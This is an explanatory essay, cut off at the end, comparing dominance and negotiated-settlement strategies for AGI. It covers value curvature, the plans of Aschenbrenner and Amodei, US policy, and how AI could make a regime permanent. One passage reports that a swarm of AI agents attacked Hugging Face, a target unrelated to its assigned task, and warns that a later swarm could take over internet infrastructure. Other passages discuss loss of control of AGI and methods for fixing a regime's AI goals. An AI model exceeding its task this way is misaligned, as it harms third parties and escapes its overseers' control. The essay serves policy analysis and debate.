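# Dominance or negotiated settlement: how states might approach AGI, and what each strategy assumes about value

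## The two strategies and the questions about value behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A government that expects AGI can try to build it first and use the lead to become too powerful for any rival to challenge. Or it can settle with its rivals by accepting mutual deterrence, agreeing on limits, sharing control, or dividing the gains. Most people who write about this choice have the United States and China in mind. They disagree about technology and war and, less obviously, about how much worse half of a very good future is than the whole of it.

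Writers define AGI differently. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a system as AGI only if it equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it more loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system could plausibly meet the looser definition years before it threatened any country's military, so it helps to check which definition a given warning relies on.

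*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the strategic argument is about superintelligence, with AGI as the step that leads to it.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had "complete world domination" in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state might acquire a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure overnight and still face that rival's nuclear missiles. Only a state that could also neutralise the missiles would hold what they call a strategic monopoly.

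Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become nearly impossible to change for a very long time. Dictators have so far died, lost wars or fallen to coups. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator whose soldiers and police are machines that obey him perfectly, which would rule out both coups and revolts. But lock-in doesn't require a dictator, and a treaty that divided up the future badly and that nobody could reopen would also qualify.

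### Why AGI might upset the balance of power

Population has long limited what a state can do. AI that does the work of skilled people loosens that limit, because a state with enough chips can turn money directly into labour. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that national power may come to depend on how good a state's AI is and how many chips the state has to run it. In *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues add that AI may also affect national power less visibly, by changing how well a government understands its strategic situation and adapts to it.

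The larger worry is that AI could speed up AI research itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that builds one AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then runs 10,000 copies of it. The copies would design a better generation, which would design the next. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

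Aschenbrenner applies the argument to weapons. By his account, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the US-led coalition in the Gulf War destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided result. He expects the advantage to extend to nuclear forces, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories would build enough interceptors to stop any remaining missiles.

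One weakness of the analogy is that the coalition already had its stealth aircraft and smart munitions in the field, with crews who knew how to use them, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in software. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that it might sometimes fail. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, raises a similar doubt. An AGI might find the route through an enemy's prepared defences that involves the fewest losses, but those losses would still be considerable.

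Belief in a decisive lead can cause trouble, however, even if no state can attain one. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, assumes that governments may recognise the tipping point only in hindsight, which gives a state that fears permanent subordination a reason to act early. The United States has reasoned this way before, though it did not act. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

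### From outright victory to outright compromise

In its pure form, the dominance strategy is a race to AGI to gain lasting military and economic superiority. A government that follows it refuses rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say the case for it rests on four beliefs: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who has that control, and that someone else is racing or will be.

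The belief that rivals are also racing is less certain than much American talk suggests. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as messy and still developing, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing but not orienting the whole field as it does in Silicon Valley. Not every American who wants to stay ahead of China wants to race to superintelligence, either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) distinguishes that race from the wish to keep a general technological advantage, and describes the latter as the dominant view in US politics at the time, even though a commission that advises Congress had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

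Under a pure settlement strategy, rivals agree on terms before anyone knows who would win. No party seeks superiority. Each accepts that the others will have AGI too, or that nobody will for a while, and that some of the future will go to people it does not much like. In return, each hopes for a smaller chance of losing everything, whether to a rival or to an AI that nobody controls.

Most actual proposals fall between dominance and negotiated settlement. Aschenbrenner's is the nearest to dominance. He would have the United States race now and, once it is clearly going to win, promise China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a regime of nonproliferation and safety rules. He wants the deal to come later because he thinks an early agreement would be too easy to break when a lead of a few months might be decisive. But the weaker party would then have to trust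 a promise that nobody could enforce. This is a problem even before the race ends, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

The next position is deterrence without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to hold back from a bid for monopoly because rivals would sabotage it, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They still want states to compete in chips, drones and economic strength. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project on the geopolitics of AGI, would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience than on threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, propose that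 the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than try to win or slow it. Their plan is hard to place between the two poles because it mostly keeps the choice between them open.

A verified slowdown requires more of both sides. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the world to first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They then want it used for a global halt until researchers can justify continuing. A halt does not settle who gets what afterwards, and they concede that it is not a complete strategy.

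A joint project goes furthest towards settlement, since the parties build the system together and none has a private lead to exploit. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* proposes a shared programme of this kind, under multilateral oversight that each state can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, and liken it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They add that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

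Barnett and Scher also rate the dangers of each strategy. They give a US national project a high risk of lost control over AI, of war and of bad lock-in. They rate deterrence by sabotage as high risk for war and medium for the other two. They rate the halt they favour as low risk for war and loss of control, but medium for lock-in. These ratings are judgements, and they come from an institute that regards catastrophe as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. The halt's medium rating for lock-in is perhaps the most informative, because it counts against the strategy they prefer.

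### What a share of the future is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning for racing despite the danger as a prisoner's dilemma. If one state races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 2 rather than 0 if the other races), so both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by holding back.

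Suppose instead that a government would gain little more from sole control than from a shared world, and that even a race it ran alone would carry some extra chance of catastrophe. Racing alone might then be worth 2.9 instead of 4, while the other entries stay the same. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, but holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, so two governments that trust each other's restraint can both stop. The structure of the game therefore depends partly on how much more sole control is worth than a share.

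Value curvature describes how the value of an outcome grows with the resources devoted to good ends. Suppose a party could end up with either all the resources humanity will ever command or half of them, and assume for now that it places no value on what anyone else does with the rest. Let *s* be the party's share, and let the value of having everything be 1.

- On a linear view, value is simply *s*, and half of the resources is worth 0.5.
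- On a square-root view, which is one kind of concave view, value is √*s*, and half is worth about 0.71.
- On a bounded view with a low ceiling, half is worth nearly 1. If a tenth of the resources already buys almost all the good there is to have, going from half to the whole adds next to nothing.

(There are convex views too. If value went as *s*², half would be worth only 0.25. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, consider such views very implausible.)

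Moorhouse and MacAskill, philosophers who write for the research organisation Forethought, define these numbers using gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. A party with a linear view should therefore be indifferent between a guaranteed half and a coin toss for the whole, while a party with a low ceiling should much prefer the guaranteed half.

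Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many moral views support the low ceiling, though it tends to be intuitive because a rich and peaceful solar system sounds like most of what anyone could want. On a linear view, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the other half is worth nothing to this party. If the party instead values the rival's use of resources 40% as much as its own, an even split is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 on the linear view. If the rival wants exactly what this party wants, the party loses nothing by splitting.

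Value convergence is the tendency of people or societies with different starting values to reach the same values after reflection. Two societies may agree today that health and wealth are important, but both goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement is little evidence of what either society ultimately wants. Once health and wealth are plentiful, one society may try to make experience as blissful as possible while the other prefers lives of striving and achievement, and each may see the other's success as a waste. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series, compares this to two people who start walking from the same spot. They must still be close together after ten metres, but that is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that reflection doesn't lead people towards the same values. If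 it does, societies that diverge at first may still converge later.

### Whose values a state pursues

The discussion so far treats a state as if it were a person with preferences, as game theorists do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, models the race as a series of interactions between two actors, the United States and China. This simplification is reasonable for studying incentives, but a state has no single function that assigns a value to every outcome. "Its" values may be those of its leaders, those of its citizens, or those that would be applied by an impartial observer who gives everyone's interests the same weight wherever they live.

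A treaty that divides the gains from AGI evenly between two powers could look different to their citizens, their leaders and an impartial observer. Most citizens want long, healthy, prosperous lives for themselves and their families, and returns to self-interested spending typically diminish fast, so half of an enormous gain may serve them almost as well as all of it. Their leaders may care more about outranking the rival, which no division can let both sides do. An impartial observer does not care which country wins, but if she holds a linear view of value, she cares greatly how each half is used. She might reject the treaty on those grounds even if the citizens were satisfied, or prefer it to a national victory that the leaders would celebrate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate arguments about national interest from arguments about impartial value because showing that a country would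 benefit from winning does not show that the world would.

None of these profiles is fixed. Forethought points out that a selfish person might want ever more galaxies, as a collector wants ever more items, which would make self-interest linear too. Many citizens also care about national standing.

The dangers also fall unevenly. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival, but the people they govern may well not accept those odds. Citizens might not benefit even if their state won. Barnett and Scher list an authoritarian power grab among the failures that a US national project would have to avoid, and a government strong enough to impose its will on every other state could probably do the same to its own citizens.

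Whichever of these standards one adopts, the choice between dominance and settlement turns on the same questions, though the answers may differ from one standard to another:

- How much is a partial share of the future worth next to the whole?
- Can any state win a decisive lead, and how much risk of war, or of losing control of AI, does it take on by trying?
- How much worse would the future be if the rival won, and could anyone later undo the result?
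- Would the two societies come to want the same things, given time to reflect?
- If they would not, how much could they gain by moral trade, meaning an exchange that leaves the world better by the moral lights of each party, and how much of that gain could threats destroy?

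## The case for democracies winning outright

The best-known arguments for a dominance strategy come from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Both want democracies to develop the most powerful AI well before authoritarian states, especially China. They see a large lead mainly as leverage to set terms that no rival would accept from an equal, and neither proposes conquest. They disagree about who should hold the lead and what the terms should be, and Amodei has since changed his mind about how fast to go.

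### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

If AI research speeds up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, AI systems might go from about as capable as people to far more capable in a few months. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that the first state with superhuman AI hackers could shut down a rival's military before using the technology more widely. A country that falls behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks it could not make up for falling behind on superintelligence.

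He also thinks China could get there first. When he wrote, in June 2024, Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. That would raise the cost of a data centre by much less, because manufacturing is a small part of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips are only 50 to 60% of a data centre's cost. Electricity might matter more, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American labs had better algorithms, but he thought a spy could pass on the essentials in a one-hour call. So his most urgent demand is for security at the labs. Without it, he expects China to match whatever they achieve.

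The part about chips has not held up so far. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the paper's account of the models themselves is much closer to what Aschenbrenner feared. It puts Chinese labs only months behind, thanks to talent, smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and large-scale copying of American models' outputs.

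Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety reasons. A developer two years ahead could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that it can control its systems, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research (work on getting AI to do what its developers intend). He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A developer only two months ahead would risk its position by doing either.

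This only works if the leader knows how far ahead it is and is willing to give up some of that lead for caution. The first condition is hard to meet because rival programmes are secret. Aschenbrenner's own argument makes the second harder to meet. He tells officials that a few months could decide who rules whom, and an official who believes him will be very reluctant to give up even one.

Aschenbrenner calls the idea of agreeing with China to go slowly "fanciful", and he argues by comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by cheating and rushing to build more. If both had been close to zero warheads, a small hidden stockpile would have been enough. He thinks AI resembles the near-zero case, because a state that cheated could be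 too far ahead to catch within months. His conclusion therefore depends on how soon the other side would notice the cheating and on whether a few months would really be decisive.

His argument rests largely on fear of a permanent dictatorship, but he also gives a more modest reason for preferring democracies. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he trusts systems that can experiment and correct their mistakes. This reasoning is attractive, but it is in tension with his plan for the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", because a country strong enough to do that could also ignore correction from outside.

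### Amodei's entente

Amodei set out his version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay that is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, highlights the prospect of a century of medical progress in a decade. These benefits matter to the strategy because they are what the winners could offer.

Amodei calls the plan an "entente". A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It uses the resulting AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually the remaining adversaries are isolated and better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. He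 compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that from 1953 offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and hopes the plan might lead to an "eternal 1991".

Aschenbrenner also speaks of democratic allies, but in his plan the United States wins first and bargains afterwards. In the entente, the coalition starts bargaining early, with countries that aren't rivals, and bargains with the main adversary last. An undecided country can see how the coalition treats its earlier members before it joins. It also has a reason to join soon if it expects the terms to get worse.

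For the entente to work, a temporary lead has to last long enough to be useful. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* addressed this in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost. He expected two AI powers if China could get millions of chips, and only one, at least for a time, if it couldn't. AI that helped to build better AI might then make the lead durable. He concluded that export controls on chips had become more important.

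### What Amodei changed and what he kept

A coalition that wins with AI could also use it against its own citizens. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks for limits on what democracies may do with AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his rule as using AI only in ways that don't make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He considers fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions harder cases, because a democracy might need them to defend itself, and asks for great care and guardrails in their use.

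The rule restrains governments only if somebody can enforce it. During a race, courts, legislators and the companies would be best placed to do so, but all of them would be under pressure not to slow the national effort.

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 gives the strategy numbers. It argues that tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company rejects the picture of a race with a finishing line and describes a continuing contest over the capability of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and political stability. It considers model capability the most important of these, but thinks China could still come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it put them to use faster and sold them more cheaply. Anthropic also gives Aschenbrenner's safety argument a commercial side: if Chinese labs are close behind, American companies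 will feel more pressure to release models without proper testing. (Anthropic competes with those labs, so the measures it recommends would also help its business. That's a reason to check its estimates against other people's, though not to dismiss them.)

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) appeared in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes its idea of cooperation as an alliance of like-minded democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to wall off the autocracies. At that point, the entente proposal of 2024 was still largely intact.

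The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason is that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI. His second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

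His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk without the United States losing its lead.

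Amodei (2026) followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation. Companies would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also still wants chip controls, along with limits on China's remote use of data centres, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

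So between 2024 and 2026 he replaced "scale quickly" with "slow down", and he made coordination with China an immediate aim. He still wanted to stay ahead. A country can slow down and keep its lead if it holds its rival back by at least as much.

Whether that is realistic depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. If American labs held back new models for longer, Chinese labs would have less to learn from. Limiting American labs' computing power would shrink their lead more, though probably not eliminate it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the opposite view and supports President Trump's refusal to slow down.

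### How far US policy follows the strategy

The United States was trying to hold China back before either man wrote. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, general concern about the misuse of AI turned into concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or get to AGI first. In October 2022 the United States brought in sweeping export controls to slow China's progress, while encouraging its own companies to pursue AGI.

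In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot enact its own proposals, made the most explicit official call for a race. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the highest defence priority rating for the goods they need. A year later Trump signed an executive order for a "Genesis Mission". The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to build an AI platform for scientific research.

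Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but by winning it mostly means having the largest AI ecosystem and persuading other countries to build on American chips and models. This is an ambitious industrial policy, but it doesn't require anyone to reach superintelligence first or to use it against a rival's nuclear forces.

The US government has also relaxed the controls Aschenbrenner and Amodei consider essential. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the government. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the 2024 forecasts against events, counts looser export controls and commercial deals among the developments Aschenbrenner did not expect. In November 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress to pass three bills on chips.

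Relations with allies don't look much like an entente either. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. The order covered citizens of allied democracies as well as Chinese citizens. It showed that the United States, the coalition's leading member, could withdraw access to the best AI over a weekend, even though that access may be the coalition's main attraction.

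Trump responded to the September essay by saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all supported Amodei's proposal, so for once the companies were asking for more restraint than the White House wanted. But later that month the White House signed an accord on superintelligence that, by Amodei's account, encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

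Other parts of the government hold other views. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, takes a position close to Aschenbrenner's. It calls on the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and warns that the winner would still face existential risks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The president's policy shares the dominance strategy's goal and some of its tools, but it leaves out the tight security and the close coalition, and it barely addresses what happens after the win.

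### Whether the winner would control what it built

In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy undermines American national security, whatever one's views on ethics or geopolitics. People are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, he says, so the first country to build it would lose control of it, and every other country would suffer too. He calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would end up no better off than the loser. He proposes that each country set safety standards for its own companies and pursue AI tools that people can control.

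How much this objection should count depends on what China would do, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a world in which democracies win and keep control of their AI has a value of 1, and a world in which nobody has control has a value of 0. Let *c* be the chance that the winner keeps control, and *s* the value of a world in which both sides hold back. If China would hold back too, racing is worth *c* and restraint is worth *s*, so someone who puts *s* at 0.7 should race only if they think the chance of keeping control is above 70%.

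Now suppose that China races regardless, that a world in which China wins and keeps control is worth 0.5, and that China has an 80% chance of keeping control when nobody is close behind. Restraint by the democracies is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so racing is better if they have more than a 40% chance of keeping control in a tight race. This generously assumes that they are certain to win. If control is close to impossible for everyone, as Tegmark believes, racing gains nothing in this second case and loses *s* in the first.

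All these numbers are invented, but they show that Tegmark's argument holds only if the chance of controlling AGI is very low or a rival would also stop. He thinks it plausible that a rival would stop, since no government wants its own companies to build something that would overthrow it.

Aschenbrenner would reply that *c* rises with the length of the lead, because a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. Amodei makes a broader version of this point in his November essay. He says the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

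Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doesn't find this enough. He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes careful work will keep the risk acceptable, or of how Anthropic would discover it was wrong in time to stop. He also wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, which would separate the China argument from the rest. If Amodei says yes, his case for building depends on rivals not pausing, but if he says no, rivals aren't the main reason and he needs to argue more fully that the technology is safe.

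Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's case depends on AI being powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Bauschard then asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

Events since 2024 have somewhat strengthened Tegmark's case. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading American company, and Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that the leading companies had less control than they intended while they were still ahead of China, though they don't prove that control is impossible. By proposing to slow down, Amodei concedes much of Tegmark's objection. The two still disagree about whether a year or two of extra work would be enough, and neither has much more than judgement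 to go on.

### Why a rival would accept the winner's terms

If the democracies win and keep control, Aschenbrenner would offer China noninterference and shared benefits. Amodei would offer the last adversaries the bargain that other countries had already accepted. Anthropic writes that a lead is a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states". Each plan ends in a settlement, but the winner sets the terms instead of negotiating them.

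China would have to decide how to act well before it saw the offer. Aschenbrenner hopes his late offer would prevent a last-minute military attempt to sabotage the Western effort. But he also expects a limited period before one state gains a permanent lead, with "tremendous" incentives to strike first. An offer made after that period can't reassure anyone during it, unless China already expects the offer and believes it.

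China would find it hard to believe a US promise about the terms it would get after losing. As long as China can retaliate, the United States has a selfish reason to keep its word. A decisive US victory would remove that reason, and a later president could revise the terms with little risk. China would therefore have less reason to trust the promise the more completely the dominance strategy succeeded.

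Aschenbrenner points to the nuclear age, when the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, and says this is the only path "that's been shown to work". The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the countries that gave something up were mostly those without a bomb, while the main rival, the Soviet Union, kept its deterrent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years before Atoms for Peace, and helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a nuclear power. In 1946, when the United States had a monopoly, it offered international control through the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own weapons.

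The terms are a further difficulty. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would leave the Chinese Communist Party in power at home, so the party might at least want it. Amodei's original bargain offered countries the benefits in return for supporting the spread of democracy. His phrase "eternal 1991" recalls the triumph of liberal democracy, but the Soviet Communist Party also lost power that year. Chinese leaders could reasonably read the phrase as a plan to remove them, in which case they would have little to lose by resisting.

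A coalition's promises might be easier to believe than a single victor's. Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean companies supply machines and chips that the United States can't easily replace, so their governments could object if it broke its word. But their influence would last only as long as American AI needed their factories. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* favors giving authority over the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition, with the United Nations involved.

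Bargaining earlier would help more. If the two governments exchange small commitments while each can still walk away, China can see whether the United States keeps its own before having to rely on a large one. Amodei moves toward this in his recent essays, though he would keep the chip controls in place throughout. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger", and would start from what both countries stand to lose. In the first public response from Beijing, the Global Times, a state newspaper, described the September proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

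## Racing to prevent a rival's permanent rule

A government can want to win the race to AGI simply because it believes a rival's victory would be terrible and irreversible, even if it expects no great benefit from winning.

Amodei makes this defensive case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and most people will only go so far, but AI would have no such limits. A country that also used such AI to overpower others could create a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, autocratic government and a working surveillance state, and he thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims. The argument depends both on how bad life under such a regime would be and on the regime being permanent, which no regime has been so far.

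### How AGI could make a regime permanent

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists the main reasons governments have been unstable: foreigners intervene, leaders age and die, new technology favours new values, and people rebel. AGI could weaken or remove all of these.

Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and police join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems ran the army, the power stations and the administration, the regime would not need anyone's cooperation. Other rebellions succeed even though the regime's supporters fight them, but those rebels would have to defeat a government that could build as many loyal AI systems as it could afford and use them to watch everyone.

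Watching everyone is less expensive than it sounds. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably had at least the processing power of a human brain. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the same watcher might cost between $300 and $15,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to lower the price further and to make governments much richer. They also doubt that a regime would need to watch people so closely, since it would mainly have to stop anyone from building a rival force or weapons of mass destruction, or from escaping into space to found a competitor.

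In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses. A dictator who chose those preferences could have a population that sincerely supported him, so his regime might eventually need no surveillance.

The regime would also have to keep the founder's goals intact. Written instructions are a poor way to do this because later readers disagree about what they mean. An AI system could instead learn the founder's aims in detail and rule on new cases. The regime could store several copies and compare them. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of a particular error, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The regime would keep the copies far apart so that an earthquake could not destroy them all.

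An AI system can change its goals as it learns about the world, even if its original version is stored perfectly. To guard against this, the regime could restart the original version for each important decision, brief several copies in different ways, and follow the majority's answer. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. A very cautious regime could also forbid any philosophy that might change its systems' values.

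Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about this step than about the storage of information, because they can't rule out every source of drift. The step also assumes that the regime can give AI the intended goals. If it can't, the likely result is rule by AI that nobody controls, so the would-be dictator's failure might not leave anyone else better off.

The economist Bryan Caplan stressed in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that succession is a weak point of totalitarian rule. A totalitarian state wants to shield its future leaders from foreign ideas. But Caplan argues in a passage he posted on Econlib (2005) that as long as freer states exist, it must expose them to those ideas or fall dangerously far behind. An AI system that never aged would remove the need to choose a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, then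 filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that suggests the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, presumably because most would soon lose power for some other reason. An ageless ruler is therefore much more dangerous if he also has an army that can't desert him.

The remaining threat to a regime comes from outside powers. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Soviet party members lost faith partly because people abroad were visibly richer and happier. A regime that ruled the world would face neither problem. A regime could also be secure without ruling the world if new technology made defence so much easier than attack that nobody could dislodge it. Amodei fears a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several autocracies balance one another's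 power and are almost impossible to overthrow from within.

A regime wouldn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the danger to the regime shrinks quickly enough. A regime with a 10% chance of falling in each period, however long, will eventually fall. If the chance halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, which is one reason people who accept the defensive argument find it so urgent.

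The likelihood of permanent totalitarian rule is very uncertain. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. *Stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates the risk at below 1% over roughly the next century. These figures are closer than they look, since 5% over a thousand years is about 0.5% per century at a constant rate. But the defensive case for racing depends on the chance of permanent tyranny *if* China wins, which neither source estimates. 80,000 Hours says its figure is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

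In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". A limit that distant would probably not reassure the people living under that power.

### Why a cautious state might race

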